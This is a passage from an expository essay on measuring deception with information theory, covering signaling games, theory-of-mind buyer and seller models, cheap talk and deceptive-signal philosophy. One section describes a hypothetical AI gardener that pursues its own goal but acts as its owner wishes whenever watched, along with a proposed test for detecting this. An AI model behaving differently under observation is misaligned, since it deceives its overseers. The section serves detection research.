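The suspicious seller is also much less mistaken about the buyer he faces. The divergence between the policy he assumes and the ToM(3) buyer's real policy is far smaller than it is for the ToM(0) seller facing the ToM(1) buyer. Alon and colleagues infer that deeper reasoning brings diminishing returns, at least in settings like this one, and they attribute this largely to the ToM(2) seller's cautious pricing. The computation required keeps growing with depth, since an agent at level k has to solve on the order of |M|^k planning problems, where |M| is the number of types the other agent might be.

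### Suspicion of people who are not scheming

A ToM(2) seller assumes that every buyer is exactly one level below him, so he misreads a naive buyer's choice as strategic. If she walks 7 steps to an apple, he concludes that it is worth at least 8.38 to her and charges that much. But naive buyers make that walk whenever the apple is worth more than 7 to them, and 46% of those who make it refuse his price and buy an orange for 1.63. He takes an average of 5.28 from each naive buyer who walks to the apple, while a trusting seller would have charged 7 and sold it to all of them.

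Suspicion loses the seller an average of 0.54 per naive buyer at that distance, but gains him 0.25 per ToM(1) buyer. If he had to treat all buyers alike, he would do better to trust them once about a third were naive.

*Between Prudence and Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found similar losses in the repeated ultimatum game. Simulated agents lost both trust and reward when their theory of mind was too sophisticated for the agents they played with. A longer study, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), examined how this happens over 12 rounds, with 20 simulations of each pairing.

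The receiver in that study may face a sender that makes random offers. A ToM(0) receiver recognises such a sender after 2 rounds on average, while a ToM(2) receiver takes 5. The ToM(2) receiver needs more evidence because it accounts for ToM(1) senders, which would imitate randomness to get poor offers accepted. Meanwhile, the receiver loses money on every offer it refuses. In the workshop version, which used 10 rounds, the ToM(2) receiver was also slower to reach 99% certainty and lost money against random senders.

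The ToM(2) receiver makes a worse error with naive senders who are not random. Such a sender opens with an offer near zero, offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. A ToM(0) receiver recognizes this pattern and keeps refusing until the offers improve, in one pairing until they reach half the money. The ToM(2) receiver expects a strategic sender, who would open with a generous offer to pass for random. The low opening offer fits none of the strategic senders she can imagine, so she concludes that the offers are random and accepts most of them. Her acceptances give the sender no reason to offer more, so she never sees the evidence that would correct her.

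Belief change would be a poor measure of this receiver's suspicion. Her beliefs move slowly when the sender is random, as the measure would lead one to expect, but they move quickly towards the wrong answer when the sender is naive, and she ends up accepting whatever she is offered. She makes both errors because she overestimates the other player.

Alon and colleagues also raised the softmax temperature from 0.01 to 1, which made every sender behave more erratically. The ToM(2) receiver then mistook a random sender for a strategic one making unintended errors, and no longer saw its offers as a ruse. In the model, therefore, erratic behaviour leads to a false suspicion of malice only if the receiver also thinks it is intentional. Alon and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism for paranoia. They tested no human participants and leave the experiment with patients to future work.

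The strict hierarchy of levels causes much of the trouble, and the 2024 paper suggests letting an agent spread its belief over several levels at once. A seller in the fruit shop could then be partly skeptical. If he thought that half his customers were naive and half were ToM(1) buyers, seeing a buyer take an apple at distance 1 would shift his beliefs by 0.02 bits, and he would charge 5.125, halfway between the trusting price and the suspicious one.

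### Noticing that something is wrong

A ToM(0) receiver cannot consider that the sender is planning around her beliefs. Bayes' rule only lets her redistribute confidence among the types of sender she already has in mind, so if the real sender is none of these, she will end up favouring a wrong type. The defence in *ℵ-IPOMDP* also lets her conclude that none of the types fits. The paper compares this to seeing a player make a move that no one should make in equilibrium, which means that some assumption must be wrong.

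In the 2024 preprint, Alon and colleagues equip the receiver with two checks, which she runs after every round of the ultimatum game.

The receiver first checks whether the sender's offers look typical. For each type of sender, she simulates many sequences of offers and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. If the real sequence compresses much more or much less than those simulated for a type, she rules that type out. A parameter δ sets how extreme the result must be.

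In the second check, she compares her total earnings so far with the totals each type would probably have given her, within limits set by a parameter ω. A type that fails either check stays excluded for the rest of the game. When no type remains, she refuses every further offer, which lowers both players' earnings. The sender knows this in advance, so the refusal works as a threat.

Because of the threat, the ToM(1) sender can no longer keep nearly everything after its generous opening. It must vary its offers and hold the receiver's total within the range a random sender would produce. It still pretends to be random, and it simulates the checks to find out how much it can keep without failing them. At δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

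A lower ratio means a more even split, but both players can also earn less. Alon and colleagues simulated 25 combinations of δ and ω. Against the less demanding of two ToM(1) senders, some combinations left the receiver's earnings roughly intact, while others cut them by more than half compared with the game without checks. The more demanding sender kept playing only when the checks were loose. Against a random sender, tight checks raised false alarms, and the receiver gave up money by refusing its offers. No setting was best against all three senders. The number of runs behind these averages is unclear, since the text gives 50 per combination and the figure's caption gives 20.

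The preprint also tests the idea in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The row player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the column player has to guess it from the row player's moves. A ToM(1) row player bluffs about the table, but a ToM(2) column player sees through the bluff and wins 2 points a round. The row player cannot understand why it keeps losing, but the typicality check lets it detect that its opponent is behaving oddly. It then switches to the move whose worst outcome is least bad, which is also the honest move, and neither player ends up gaining or losing anything.

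### What survives when both sides know the game

In every pairing so far, at least one agent has a wrong model of the other, or no model at all. An agent is right only about a partner exactly one level below it, and that partner cannot be right in return because it models only agents below its own level. Economists usually ask what happens in equilibrium, where each side knows the other's policy and neither wants to change its own. Crawford and Sobel (1982) answered this in *Strategic Information Transmission* for messages that don't directly affect payoffs, known as cheap talk.

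In the standard example, the sender sees a number θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and sends any message it likes. The receiver then chooses an action y. The receiver wants y to equal θ, and the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed bias b. Their payoffs are

$$U_R = -(y-\theta)^2, \qquad U_S = -(y-\theta-b)^2$$

Exact reports cannot survive, because if the receiver believed them, the sender would add b to every one, but a coarse report that gives only the interval containing θ can. The receiver responds to it by choosing the midpoint of that interval. A sender whose θ lies on the boundary between two intervals must find their midpoints equally good, so each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it. Since the widths must add up to 1, there can be at most N intervals, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

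Because θ determines the message in such an equilibrium, the mutual information between them is the entropy of the intervals:

| Sender's bias b | Widths of the intervals | Information that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 1.40 bits |
| 1/10 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.88 bits |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 bits |

For b = 1/10, the midpoints are 0.15 and 0.65. A sender with θ = 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both. At b = 1/4, only one interval remains and the receiver ignores every message, even though the two sides' preferred actions are only a quarter of the scale apart. These are the most informative equilibria. For any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message.

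With b = 1/20, the sender wants to exaggerate, so the receiver is more skeptical of high reports than low ones. A message that θ lies in the top interval moves the receiver's belief by 0.91 bits, while a message that it lies in the bottom interval moves it by 2.91 bits. Reporting a low value is like walking to the far apple in the fruit shop, because a sender who gains from exaggeration would avoid it. The receiver still learns far less than the sender knows, even though neither has a mistaken model of the other.

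Free messages can carry information only when the two sides' interests partly agree. In the fruit shop, the buyer and seller disagree completely about prices. Suppose the buyer could announce her taste before the seller set his prices, without walking anywhere. Apple lovers would choose whichever announcement led to cheap apples. The seller would realise that apple lovers were making it and raise the price of apples, so no announcement could stay informative and zero bits would survive.

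A walk can carry information where an announcement cannot, because a buyer gives something up by making a misleading walk. The distance is the same for everybody, but only an apple lover gets full value from the apple at the end. At distance 1, an orange lover gives up so little by taking the apple that any buyer can imitate an apple lover. At distance 8, the walk is worthwhile only for a buyer who values the apple above 9.75.

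The totals for the two models are not directly comparable. The shopper picks one of two fruits, so her choice can reveal at most 1 bit on average, even if she is completely honest. Crawford and Sobel's sender can use any number of messages, and only the bias limits how much they convey.

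## Does a fall in mutual information show deception?

A buyer's choices may tell the seller less because she is hiding her preference or because she is distracted. Suppose both fruits are 5 steps away and the buyer is naive, meaning she ignores the seller. At an inverse temperature of 0.5, her choice transmits 0.54 bits about her preference. At 0.05, her choice is more random. Her chance of taking the apple lies between 38% and 62% whatever she prefers, and her choice transmits only about 0.015 bits. The ToM(1) buyer's planned bluffs, calculated without noise, remove only a quarter of a bit at the same distance. A seller who treated lost information as a sign of deceit would therefore suspect the distracted buyer more than the one who was bluffing.

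### Wrong nine times in ten

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a buyer is honest because mutual information has not fallen. In the two-taste shop, the choices of a buyer who takes the fruit she likes less nine times in ten give exactly as much information about her tastes as those of the mostly honest buyer.

Custy and Rowe, in *Conditional Entropy for Deception Analysis*, explain this with communication channels. If a channel gets every symbol wrong, the receiver can recover the whole message by swapping the symbols. A channel that gets half of them wrong at random is useless, because the receiver can't tell which ones are right. A deceiver who makes A look like B and B look like A therefore takes a risk by succeeding too often, since a target who notices the pattern can choose the opposite of what the evidence suggests. Custy and Rowe call deception that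 succeeds half the time the most effective "risk-free" deception.

In one of their examples, British planners in Cairo discovered around 1942 that the Germans could recognise dummy aircraft by the struts that held up their wings. Brigadier Dudley Clarke responded by putting struts under the wings of the real aircraft too, so the struts carried no information about which aircraft were real. If struts had appeared only on the real ones, the Germans could have learned to reverse their reading.

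Many deceptions work in only one direction. A taxpayer with a high income may pose as a low earner, but low earners don't pose as rich. Custy and Rowe model this as a Z-channel, in which one input always arrives intact and the other sometimes changes. The half-pooling buyer fits this model because apple lovers always take the apple and orange lovers take it half the time. Custy and Rowe measure deception by the conditional entropy of the true state given the target's inference, which is 0.689 bits for this buyer.

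The fall in mutual information depends on whether the target can tell deceivers from honest agents. Suppose that half of a market's goods are bad, and that half of the vendors are honest while the others always pass off bad goods as good. A customer who knows which vendors are honest has an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about a good's quality. If every vendor instead lies about half of the bad goods, the uncertainty rises to 0.689 bits, although the customer hears the same number of false claims.

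Conditional entropy fits Custy and Rowe's definition of deception poorly. They define deception as presenting a specific false version of reality to change the target's actions for the deceiver's benefit, and they exclude attempts merely to obscure the truth. They quote the deception historian Barton Whaley, who says a successful deception leaves an adversary "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". But conditional entropy measures the uncertainty of someone who knows how often the ruse succeeds, whereas a target who is certain and wrong has no doubts. For a ruse that runs both ways, the entropy approaches zero as success approaches 100%.

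Other researchers do count obscurity as deception. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) adopts a definition of "equivocal" deception, in which the observer finds the real goal and a decoy equally likely. It distinguishes this from "diversionary" deception, in which the observer infers any wrong goal, and "targeted" deception, in which the observer infers a specific wrong goal that the deceiver chose in advance. Under this definition, a seller who starts and remains undecided between two tastes would be a victim of equivocal deception, even though he has formed no false belief.

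### The receiver's mistaken model

Alon and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether mutual information measures deception. In the caption to their plot of mutual information, they call it the "amount of deception" by the different buyers. In the text, they say mutual information is more about the "mere hiding of information", and they judge how well a ruse works by the policy mismatch, which is the divergence of the buyer's actual policy p from the policy q that the seller assumes.

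The text is the better guide, as the inverting buyer shows. Mutual information is the same for a buyer who is honest 90% of the time and one who takes the wrong fruit 90% of the time. If the seller assumes that buyers are honest 90% of the time, the mismatch is zero for the first buyer and 2.54 bits for the second.

According to its caption, the plot of this divergence shows both the buyer's "hacking success" and the seller's error. It does show the seller's error, but the buyer need not have caused it. A ToM(2) seller who suspects a naive buyer of bluffing also has the wrong model, even though the buyer isn't trying to fool him. The divergence also doesn't show how much the wrong model reduces the accuracy of the seller's beliefs.

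### What the receiver gains by listening

A scoring rule can measure that damage. Suppose the seller states a probability for each possible taste after seeing the buyer's action, and later learns the truth. His score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to the true taste. Let q(r|a) be his posterior, worked out from the policy he assumes, and let p(r|a) be the correct one. Compared with sticking to the prior, his expected gain is

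$$G = \sum_{a,r} p(a,r)\,\log_2\frac{q(r|a)}{p(r)}$$

Multiplying and dividing by the correct posterior inside the logarithm splits the gain into two parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
G &= \sum_{a,r} p(a,r)\,\log_2\frac{p(r|a)}{p(r)} \;-\; \sum_{a,r} p(a,r)\,\log_2\frac{p(r|a)}{q(r|a)} \\
&= I(r;a) \;-\; \sum_a p(a)\,D\big(p(r|a)\,\|\,q(r|a)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The seller's gain, G, is the mutual information minus the average divergence of the correct posterior from his own. If his model is right, the divergence is zero. If G is negative, he would have done better to ignore the buyer.

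Weather forecasters use a more general form of this result. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) shows that the expected score of a probability forecast splits into three terms whenever the scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that only honest probabilities give the best expected score. "Uncertainty" is how hard the weather is to predict from long-run frequencies alone. "Resolution" is how much the forecasts distinguish between occasions, and for the logarithmic score it is a mutual information. "Reliability" is the penalty for miscalibration, such as when it rains on only half of the days that were given a 90% chance of rain.

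Machine-learning researchers know G as the Barber-Agakov bound, a lower limit on mutual information. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) states that the gap between the bound and the true value equals the same average divergence. *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) derives the bound by the same step as above. In that work, researchers adjust q until the gap is small, whereas in the shop q is whatever the seller believes.

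The table shows the formula's results for a seller who assumes that buyers take the fruit they prefer 90% of the time. The two preferences are equally common, and the policy mismatch is the average over both.

| Buyer's actual policy | Mutual information | Policy mismatch | Seller's gain in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 90% of the time | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | +0.531 bits |
| Half-pooling | 0.311 bits | 0.444 bits | +0.056 bits |
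| Careless, honest 70% of the time | 0.119 bits | 0.222 bits | −0.103 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 0 bits | 0.737 bits | −0.737 bits |
| Always takes the apple | 0 bits | 1.737 bits | −0.737 bits |
| Takes the wrong fruit 90% of the time | 0.531 bits | 2.536 bits | −2.005 bits |

The gains are easier to picture as probabilities. Before seeing anything, the seller gives the buyer's true taste a probability of 50%. With the honest buyer, that probability rises to a geometric average of 72%. It falls to 30% with the buyer who always takes the apple and to 12% with the one who inverts her choices.

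The log score separates the honest buyer from the inverting one, but it doesn't identify deceivers. The careless buyer is trying to be honest, yet the seller would score better by ignoring that buyer's choice, because the seller's assumption makes him overconfident. He does no worse by using the choice only if buyers follow their taste at least 73% of the time. The half-pooling buyer lowers his score less than the careless buyer does, although half of the orange lovers are posing as apple lovers. A buyer who tosses a coin lowers the score exactly as much as one who always takes the apple.

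The seller can recover some of this loss. Bröcker proves that replacing each forecast with the frequencies of the outcomes that follow it gives the best score obtainable from those forecasts. If the seller kept a record of what inverting buyers liked, he could reverse his reading of their choices and raise his score from −2.005 to +0.531 bits. With a buyer who always takes the apple, he can raise it only to zero.

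How would he notice that something was wrong? If his prior is correct, the average policy mismatch splits as follows:

$$\sum_r p(r)\,D\big(p(a|r)\,\|\,q(a|r)\big) = D\big(p(a)\,\|\,q(a)\big) + \sum_a p(a)\,D\big(p(r|a)\,\|\,q(r|a)\big)$$

The first term on the right compares how often buyers take each fruit with how often the seller expected them to, so he can detect a mismatch without knowing anyone's taste. When every buyer takes the apple, this term is 1 of the 1.737 bits. After ten such buyers, he has seen a run that had a probability of one in 1,024 under his model. The typicality check in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, which looks for sequences that compress too well or too badly, would flag such a run. Inverting buyers take apples and oranges equally often, as he expects, so the first term is zero. All 2.536 bits are then false belief, which he can detect only from their later purchases.

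In the original shop, where the preference can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the bluff is much milder. When the apple is 1 step away and every buyer takes it, a seller who expects the noisy naive policy has an average mismatch of 0.26 bits. The unexpected surplus of apples accounts for 0.20 bits of this and false belief for 0.06. This leaves him 0.06 bits worse off than if he had ignored the choice, or 0.19 bits if the published setting of 0.5 is a temperature.

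### Four ways to deceive a receiver

Deceivers can also interfere with the transmission of a message, or with the way the victim processes it. Andrew Borden, who was working on electronic warfare, and Carlo Kopp, who was studying deception in society and on computer networks, independently proposed a model of this in 1999. Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, describe its four parts and test two of them in a simulation. They start from Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the largest amount of information it can carry per second:

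$$C = W\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here W is the bandwidth, S the signal power and N the noise power. When signal and noise are equally strong, the channel carries 1 bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth. If the noise becomes 100 times as strong as the signal, that drops to 0.014 bits.

The table sets out the model. Several of its examples come from Monash Lens' *Going deep*, a popular account by Kopp.

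| Model | What the deceiver changes | Channel capacity | Effect on the victim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt degradation | Raises the noise | Falls | Uncertainty | Flooding an audience with irrelevant messages |
| Covert degradation | Weakens the signal | Falls | Belief that nothing is there | A tiger's camouflage |
| Denial | Cuts the bandwidth | Falls | Uncertainty | A squid's ink |
| Corruption | Substitutes a similar but false message | Unchanged | False belief | A harmless sawfly that resembles a wasp |
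| Subversion | Alters how the victim processes information | Unchanged | False belief or changed goals | Political "spin" |

Kopp and colleagues say that victims know when overt degradation or denial is under way, while corruption works only if it goes unnoticed. For corruption, they replace capacity with a measure of how similar the false message is to a real one. In one version, two messages are similar if a program can compress them together into little more space than one of them needs alone.

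A channel's capacity is the most information it could carry under its best use, whereas mutual information is what a particular sender's policy conveys. In the fruit shop, the seller sees without error which of two fruits the buyer takes, so his channel has a capacity of 1 bit per choice even when she always takes the apple and the mutual information is zero.

Corruption can therefore lower mutual information without changing capacity. If a bird meets wasps and harmless insects in equal numbers, and only the wasps have yellow and black stripes, the stripes give it 1 bit about whether an insect can sting. If half of the harmless insects also grow stripes, the stripes give it only 0.311 bits, although the bird sees as clearly as before. Fog could cause the same fall, but that would be degradation, so the number of bits lost doesn't identify the method.

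### Fifty agents with altered memories

The simulation by Kopp and colleagues compares degradation and corruption in a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. The simulation pairs 50 agents at random, and each remembers the last three moves that opponents made against it. Some strategies depend on this memory, such as tit for tat, which copies the most recent of those moves, while others, such as always defecting, don't use it.

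A deceiver alters its opponent's memory before they play, either by degradation, which replaces the remembered moves with random ones, or by corruption, which changes every remembered defection into cooperation. Each attempt lowers the deceiver's score by a fixed amount, whether or not it works. In each generation, two offspring of other agents replace the two lowest-scoring agents, and high scorers are more likely to breed. Each run lasted 5,001 steps, and the published results are averages over 30 runs.

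Kopp and colleagues tested degradation at costs from 0.05 to 0.3. Agents that combined it with constant defection invaded the population but remained few, because defectors who didn't deceive benefited from the confusion without bearing the cost. These few deceivers still greatly reduced the number of cooperators. When deception had no cost, defectors displaced most other strategies in just over 2,600 generations.

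Corruption was more powerful, producing larger populations of exploitative agents over a much wider range of costs. It became unsustainable only when the cost reached about 0.9. When the cost was zero, cooperation collapsed in just over 500 generations. Deceivers using corruption also spread and died away in repeated waves, which Kopp and colleagues compare to the spread of fake news on social media.

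After either degradation or corruption, the mutual information between the opponents' real moves and the victim's memory of them is zero. Whatever the opponents did, degradation makes the memory random and corruption fills it with three acts of cooperation. But if the opponents had all defected, a fair random record would be wrong about half of their moves on average, and the corrupted record would be wrong about all of them. Corruption does extra damage because it creates a false belief, which mutual information doesn't measure.

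The degradation results are another reason not to interpret noise as deceit. Game theorists had already studied how accidental errors disrupt tit for tat, and Kopp and colleagues expected deliberate confusion to disrupt it in the same way. If they are right, we can't tell from the harm to cooperation whether anyone intended it.

The simulation is less convincing as a model of fake news. Its victims cannot recognise a deceiver or punish a failed trick, and Kopp and colleagues tried only one set of payoffs. They report a remarkably good fit to an epidemic-style equation, but they fitted it to the simulation's own output. The equation has a term for each group's share of the population and for every product of two shares, so it is flexible enough to fit many patterns.

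### What a test has to add

A fall in mutual information is a fall from something, so a test needs a baseline policy, an account of how the sender would act without a reason to hide. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, uses the sender's behaviour when nobody is watching. He imagines two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking beds of native plants. One has come to think that hexagons of imported tulips are beautiful, and plants them openly. The other wants a lawn that needs little attention, but puts in native flowers whenever its owner visits. Young proposes that deception has occurred if

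$$I(r;a\,|\,\text{watched}) \ll I(r;a\,|\,\text{unwatched})$$

and if the watched behaviour also carries more information about the owner's wishes than about the agent's own goal.

The inequality alone would classify a nervous buyer as deceptive if her choices became more random when the seller looked at her, with her inverse temperature dropping from 0.5 to 0.05. The added condition excludes her, since random choices don't track anyone else's wishes. A buyer who is honest 90% of the time in private and inverts her choices in public doesn't satisfy the inequality, because her choices carry 0.531 bits about her preferences either way. Young has another quantity that would detect her, which measures how much information behaviour carries about whether anyone is watching, given the agent's goal. However, it would also flag a buyer who is just more polite when others are present.

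This approach is difficult to apply to a single agent. If a gardener has one fixed goal, the goal's entropy is zero, so the mutual information is zero too, with or without a visitor. The comparison requires either a population of agents with different goals, or an observer's prior over the goals one agent might have, along with the agent's policy under each goal.

Young suggests, but did not run, an experiment in which an agent collects items in a simple grid world. A secret type of item earns the agent a high reward when a cue indicates that no evaluation is taking place, and nothing or a penalty during evaluation. An agent that merely followed the rewards would switch items when the cue changed, without knowing that anyone was watching. It would look deceptive on Young's measure, although its behaviour matched its incentives in both conditions.

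A test for deception also needs the receiver's model of the sender, because the same action can inform one receiver and mislead another. The nervous buyer transmits 0.015 bits to a seller who knows how erratic she is. A seller who mistakes her for an ordinary naive buyer ends up 0.74 bits worse off than if he had ignored her. His loss is about the same as that of the seller in the two-taste shop whose customers all take the apple.

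She isn't deceiving him, because the change doesn't benefit her. With both fruits 5 steps away, she loses an average of 1.8 on the walk because of the extra noise. If she then buys sensibly at the noiseless trusting seller's prices, his confusion saves her only about 0.7. Always taking the less-liked fruit would make his beliefs even less accurate, but it would leave her 2.8 worse off on average than honesty, again without noise. Custy and Rowe's definition of deception requires a benefit to the deceiver. Kopp and colleagues' definition doesn't, but their simulation counts a deception as successful only if the deceiver earns more than in the same game without it.

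When a buyer who prefers oranges profits from taking a nearby apple, the gain could still be luck. The seller could find out why she took the apple by posting his prices before she chooses. If she took it to influence his prices, she would now walk to the orange, but if she took it out of carelessness, she would be as likely to take it as before.

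## When does a single signal count as deceptive?

In the two-taste shop, the half-pooling buyer's choices give a seller who knows her habits an average of 0.311 bits about her taste. But when she prefers oranges and takes an apple, the probability he assigns to her real taste falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Philosophers who study deceptive signals start with cases like this and ask whether a single signal, sent in one situation, is deceptive.

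Most of them use sender-receiver games. The world is in one of several states, the sender sees which one and sends a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. In the fruit shop, the state is the buyer's taste.

Traditionally, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis (2017), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain why this definition is too narrow for signals. A big bet at poker can make an opponent fold by raising a doubt, without convincing him of anything, and a firefly that lures its prey with a false flash presumably has no intentions about what the prey believes. In his book *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms therefore replaced the false belief with a shift in probabilities, and the intention with a benefit. For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or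 raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and it benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Skyrms measures the benefit and the harm against what each side would have got if the receiver had known the true state.

### Land, water or beach

Fallis and Lewis test this analysis on a game from Skyrms's book. They call it Game 1 and illustrate it with an imaginary species. A female is equally likely to be Terrestrial, Amphibious or Purely Aquatic. She knows her type and sends the male a signal, and he chooses where they mate. Each cell gives her payoff, then his.

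| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Purely Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and Amphibious females both do best on the beach. The male would rather take Terrestrial females to dry land and Amphibious females to the water, but to do that he needs to know which is which.

In what we can call the vague system, Terrestrial and Amphibious females send the same signal, meaning "I am one or the other", and Purely Aquatic females send a different one. After the ambiguous signal, the male gives each of the two types a probability of 1/2. He chooses the beach because it is worth 8 to him, while a guess between land and water is worth only 5. By Skyrms's analysis, an Amphibious female has now deceived him, because her signal raised the probability that she is Terrestrial from 1/3 to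 1/2, she gets 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10. But her signal also raised the probability that she is Amphibious, which is true, by the same amount.

In the mixed system, Terrestrial females signal "Terrestrial" 7/9 of the time and "Amphibious" 2/9 of the time. Amphibious females do the reverse, and Purely Aquatic females have their own signal. When an Amphibious female signals "Terrestrial", the probability the male assigns to her real type drops from 1/3 to 2/9. He still chooses the beach after either signal, because the beach gives him 8, slightly more than the 7.8 he can expect from acting on her signal.

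The mutual information between type and signal can be computed from the male's uncertainty before and after the signal. Before it, the three equally likely types have an entropy of 1.585 bits. After it, two times in three, he still has 1 bit of uncertainty under the vague system and 0.764 bits under the mixed system (the entropy of a 7/9 to 2/9 split). The rest of the time, he knows the type for certain.

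$$I_{\text{vague}} = 1.585 - \tfrac{2}{3}(1) = 0.918 \text{ bits}$$

$$I_{\text{mixed}} = 1.585 - \tfrac{2}{3}(0.764) = 1.076 \text{ bits}$$

The system with the more clearly misleading signal transmits more information. The log probability that the male assigns to an Amphibious female's real type rises by 1.22 bits when she signals that type and falls by 0.58 bits when she signals "Terrestrial". She signals her real type far more often, so he gains 0.82 bits from her on average.

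If the receiver knows the sender's policy, the log-score decomposition implies that this average can't be negative. The average for a single signal, taken over all the types who send it, can't be negative either, because it is the KL divergence of the receiver's posterior from his prior. A signal can therefore mislead such a receiver only when particular types send it.

The extra 0.158 bits in the mixed system don't change what anyone does. In both systems the male takes Terrestrial and Amphibious females to the beach and Purely Aquatic ones to the water. His choice of place carries 0.918 bits about the female's type either way, every female gets 10, and he averages 8.67.

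### What counts as being misled

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading signal that benefits the sender, but they object to how he defines both "misleading" and "benefits".

Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and you lift the third cup, which is empty. Your probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Skyrms's analysis counts this as misleading because the probability of the other empty cup has risen, even though you have only ruled out a false possibility. The ambiguous signal in the vague system causes the same shift, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that it withholds information without misleading anyone.

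Skyrms's test also gives odd results when evidence arrives in steps. Suppose three states are equally likely and the first is true. Evidence that changes the probabilities to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) counts as misleading because it raises the probability of the second state, which is false. Evidence that then reversed this change would also count as misleading, because it would raise the probability of the third state. So would evidence that instead moved the probabilities to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), for the same reason. Yet the first step and this last one together raise the probability of the true state and lower the probabilities of both false states, so the test counts the combined change as honest even though it counts each step as misleading.

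Skyrms used his definition to argue against Kant, who held that universal deception is impossible. He offered a variant of Game 1 in which every signal is deceptive by that definition and nobody has a reason to change. Fallis and Lewis reply that every signal in that variant eliminates a false state, so the receiver always ends up closer to the truth.

Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Inaccuracy can be measured in several ways. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true state, so under it a signal misleads exactly when it lowers that probability. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors over all the states, so the score also depends on how the receiver spreads the rest of his belief. Philosophers haven't settled which measure is right, and Fallis and Lewis don't choose one.

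They try to show that the choice of measure doesn't matter here. In the mixed system, an Amphibious female who signals "Terrestrial" moves the male's beliefs from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). This lowers the probability he assigns to the true state, which is the second number, but also rules out a false one. To compare the loss with the gain, they use an intermediate distribution, (2/3, 1/3, 0). It assigns the true state the same 1/3 as the starting point but puts the rest on a single false state, and no proposed measure counts that as an improvement. The male's actual belief is worse still, because it shifts probability from the true state to the Terrestrial type. So he has moved away from the truth, whichever measure we use.

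These disputes don't arise when there are only two states, because any probability that one state loses goes to the other. All parties would agree that the orange lover who takes an apple misleads the seller in the half-pooling example.

### Benefit or accident

The benefit condition is meant to exclude signals that mislead by mistake. If misleading the receiver benefits the sender, learning or natural selection will keep it going, so the receiver's error is no accident. Fallis and Lewis argue that Skyrms's version of the condition fails to exclude such mistakes because he compares the sender's payoff only with what she would get if the receiver knew everything.

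Their counterexample, Game 2, has only Terrestrial and Amphibious females. An Amphibious female sometimes signals "Terrestrial", which lowers the male's probability for her real type from 1/2 to 1/3 and gives her a payoff of 4. She would get 0 if he knew her type, so Skyrms's condition is met. But she also has a signal that both types use equally often, which doesn't change the male's beliefs, sends him to the beach and gives her 12. The misleading signal's payoff is also below her average of 4.5 across the signals she currently uses, so selection would make it rarer. Since she would do better not to mislead him, her doing so looks like an accident.

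The same question applies to Fallis and Lewis's own favourite example. In the mixed system of Game 1, an Amphibious female gets 10 whether she signals "Terrestrial" or "Amphibious", so she gains nothing by choosing the misleading signal. They answer that the system is an equilibrium, which explains why the behaviour persists, but they admit that selection doesn't favour the misleading signal. The equilibrium does little to explain why she began sending it.

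Game 3 is more convincing. The females have only two signals, one for Terrestrial females and one that the other two types share. The male responds to the shared signal with the act that suits Purely Aquatic females, which gives an Amphibious female a payoff of 2. She gets 5 if she poses as Terrestrial, so selection makes posing more common. Once Amphibious females pose 2/7 of the time, each one who does so lowers the male's probability for her real type to 2/9. This isn't deception under Skyrms's definition, because she would have got 10 if the male had known her type. His definition is therefore too narrow as well as too broad.

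Misleading signals go with less mutual information in Game 3, whereas they went with more in Game 1. Mutual information in Game 3 is 0.918 bits when no one poses, 0.698 bits when Amphibious females pose 2/7 of the time, and 0.918 bits again when they all pose, which makes the signal merely vague.

Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that deception harm the receiver. People tell white lies to spare someone embarrassment, and harm to the receiver doesn't explain why a sender misleads.

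### Overused signals and rogue senders

Two other philosophers judged whether one use of a signal is deceptive by how it relates to the signal's other uses. In a 2011 review of Skyrms's book, Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished uses that help keep a signalling system stable from uses that would undermine it if they became more common, and called the latter deceptive. The idea is appealing because people stop listening to someone who cries wolf too often.

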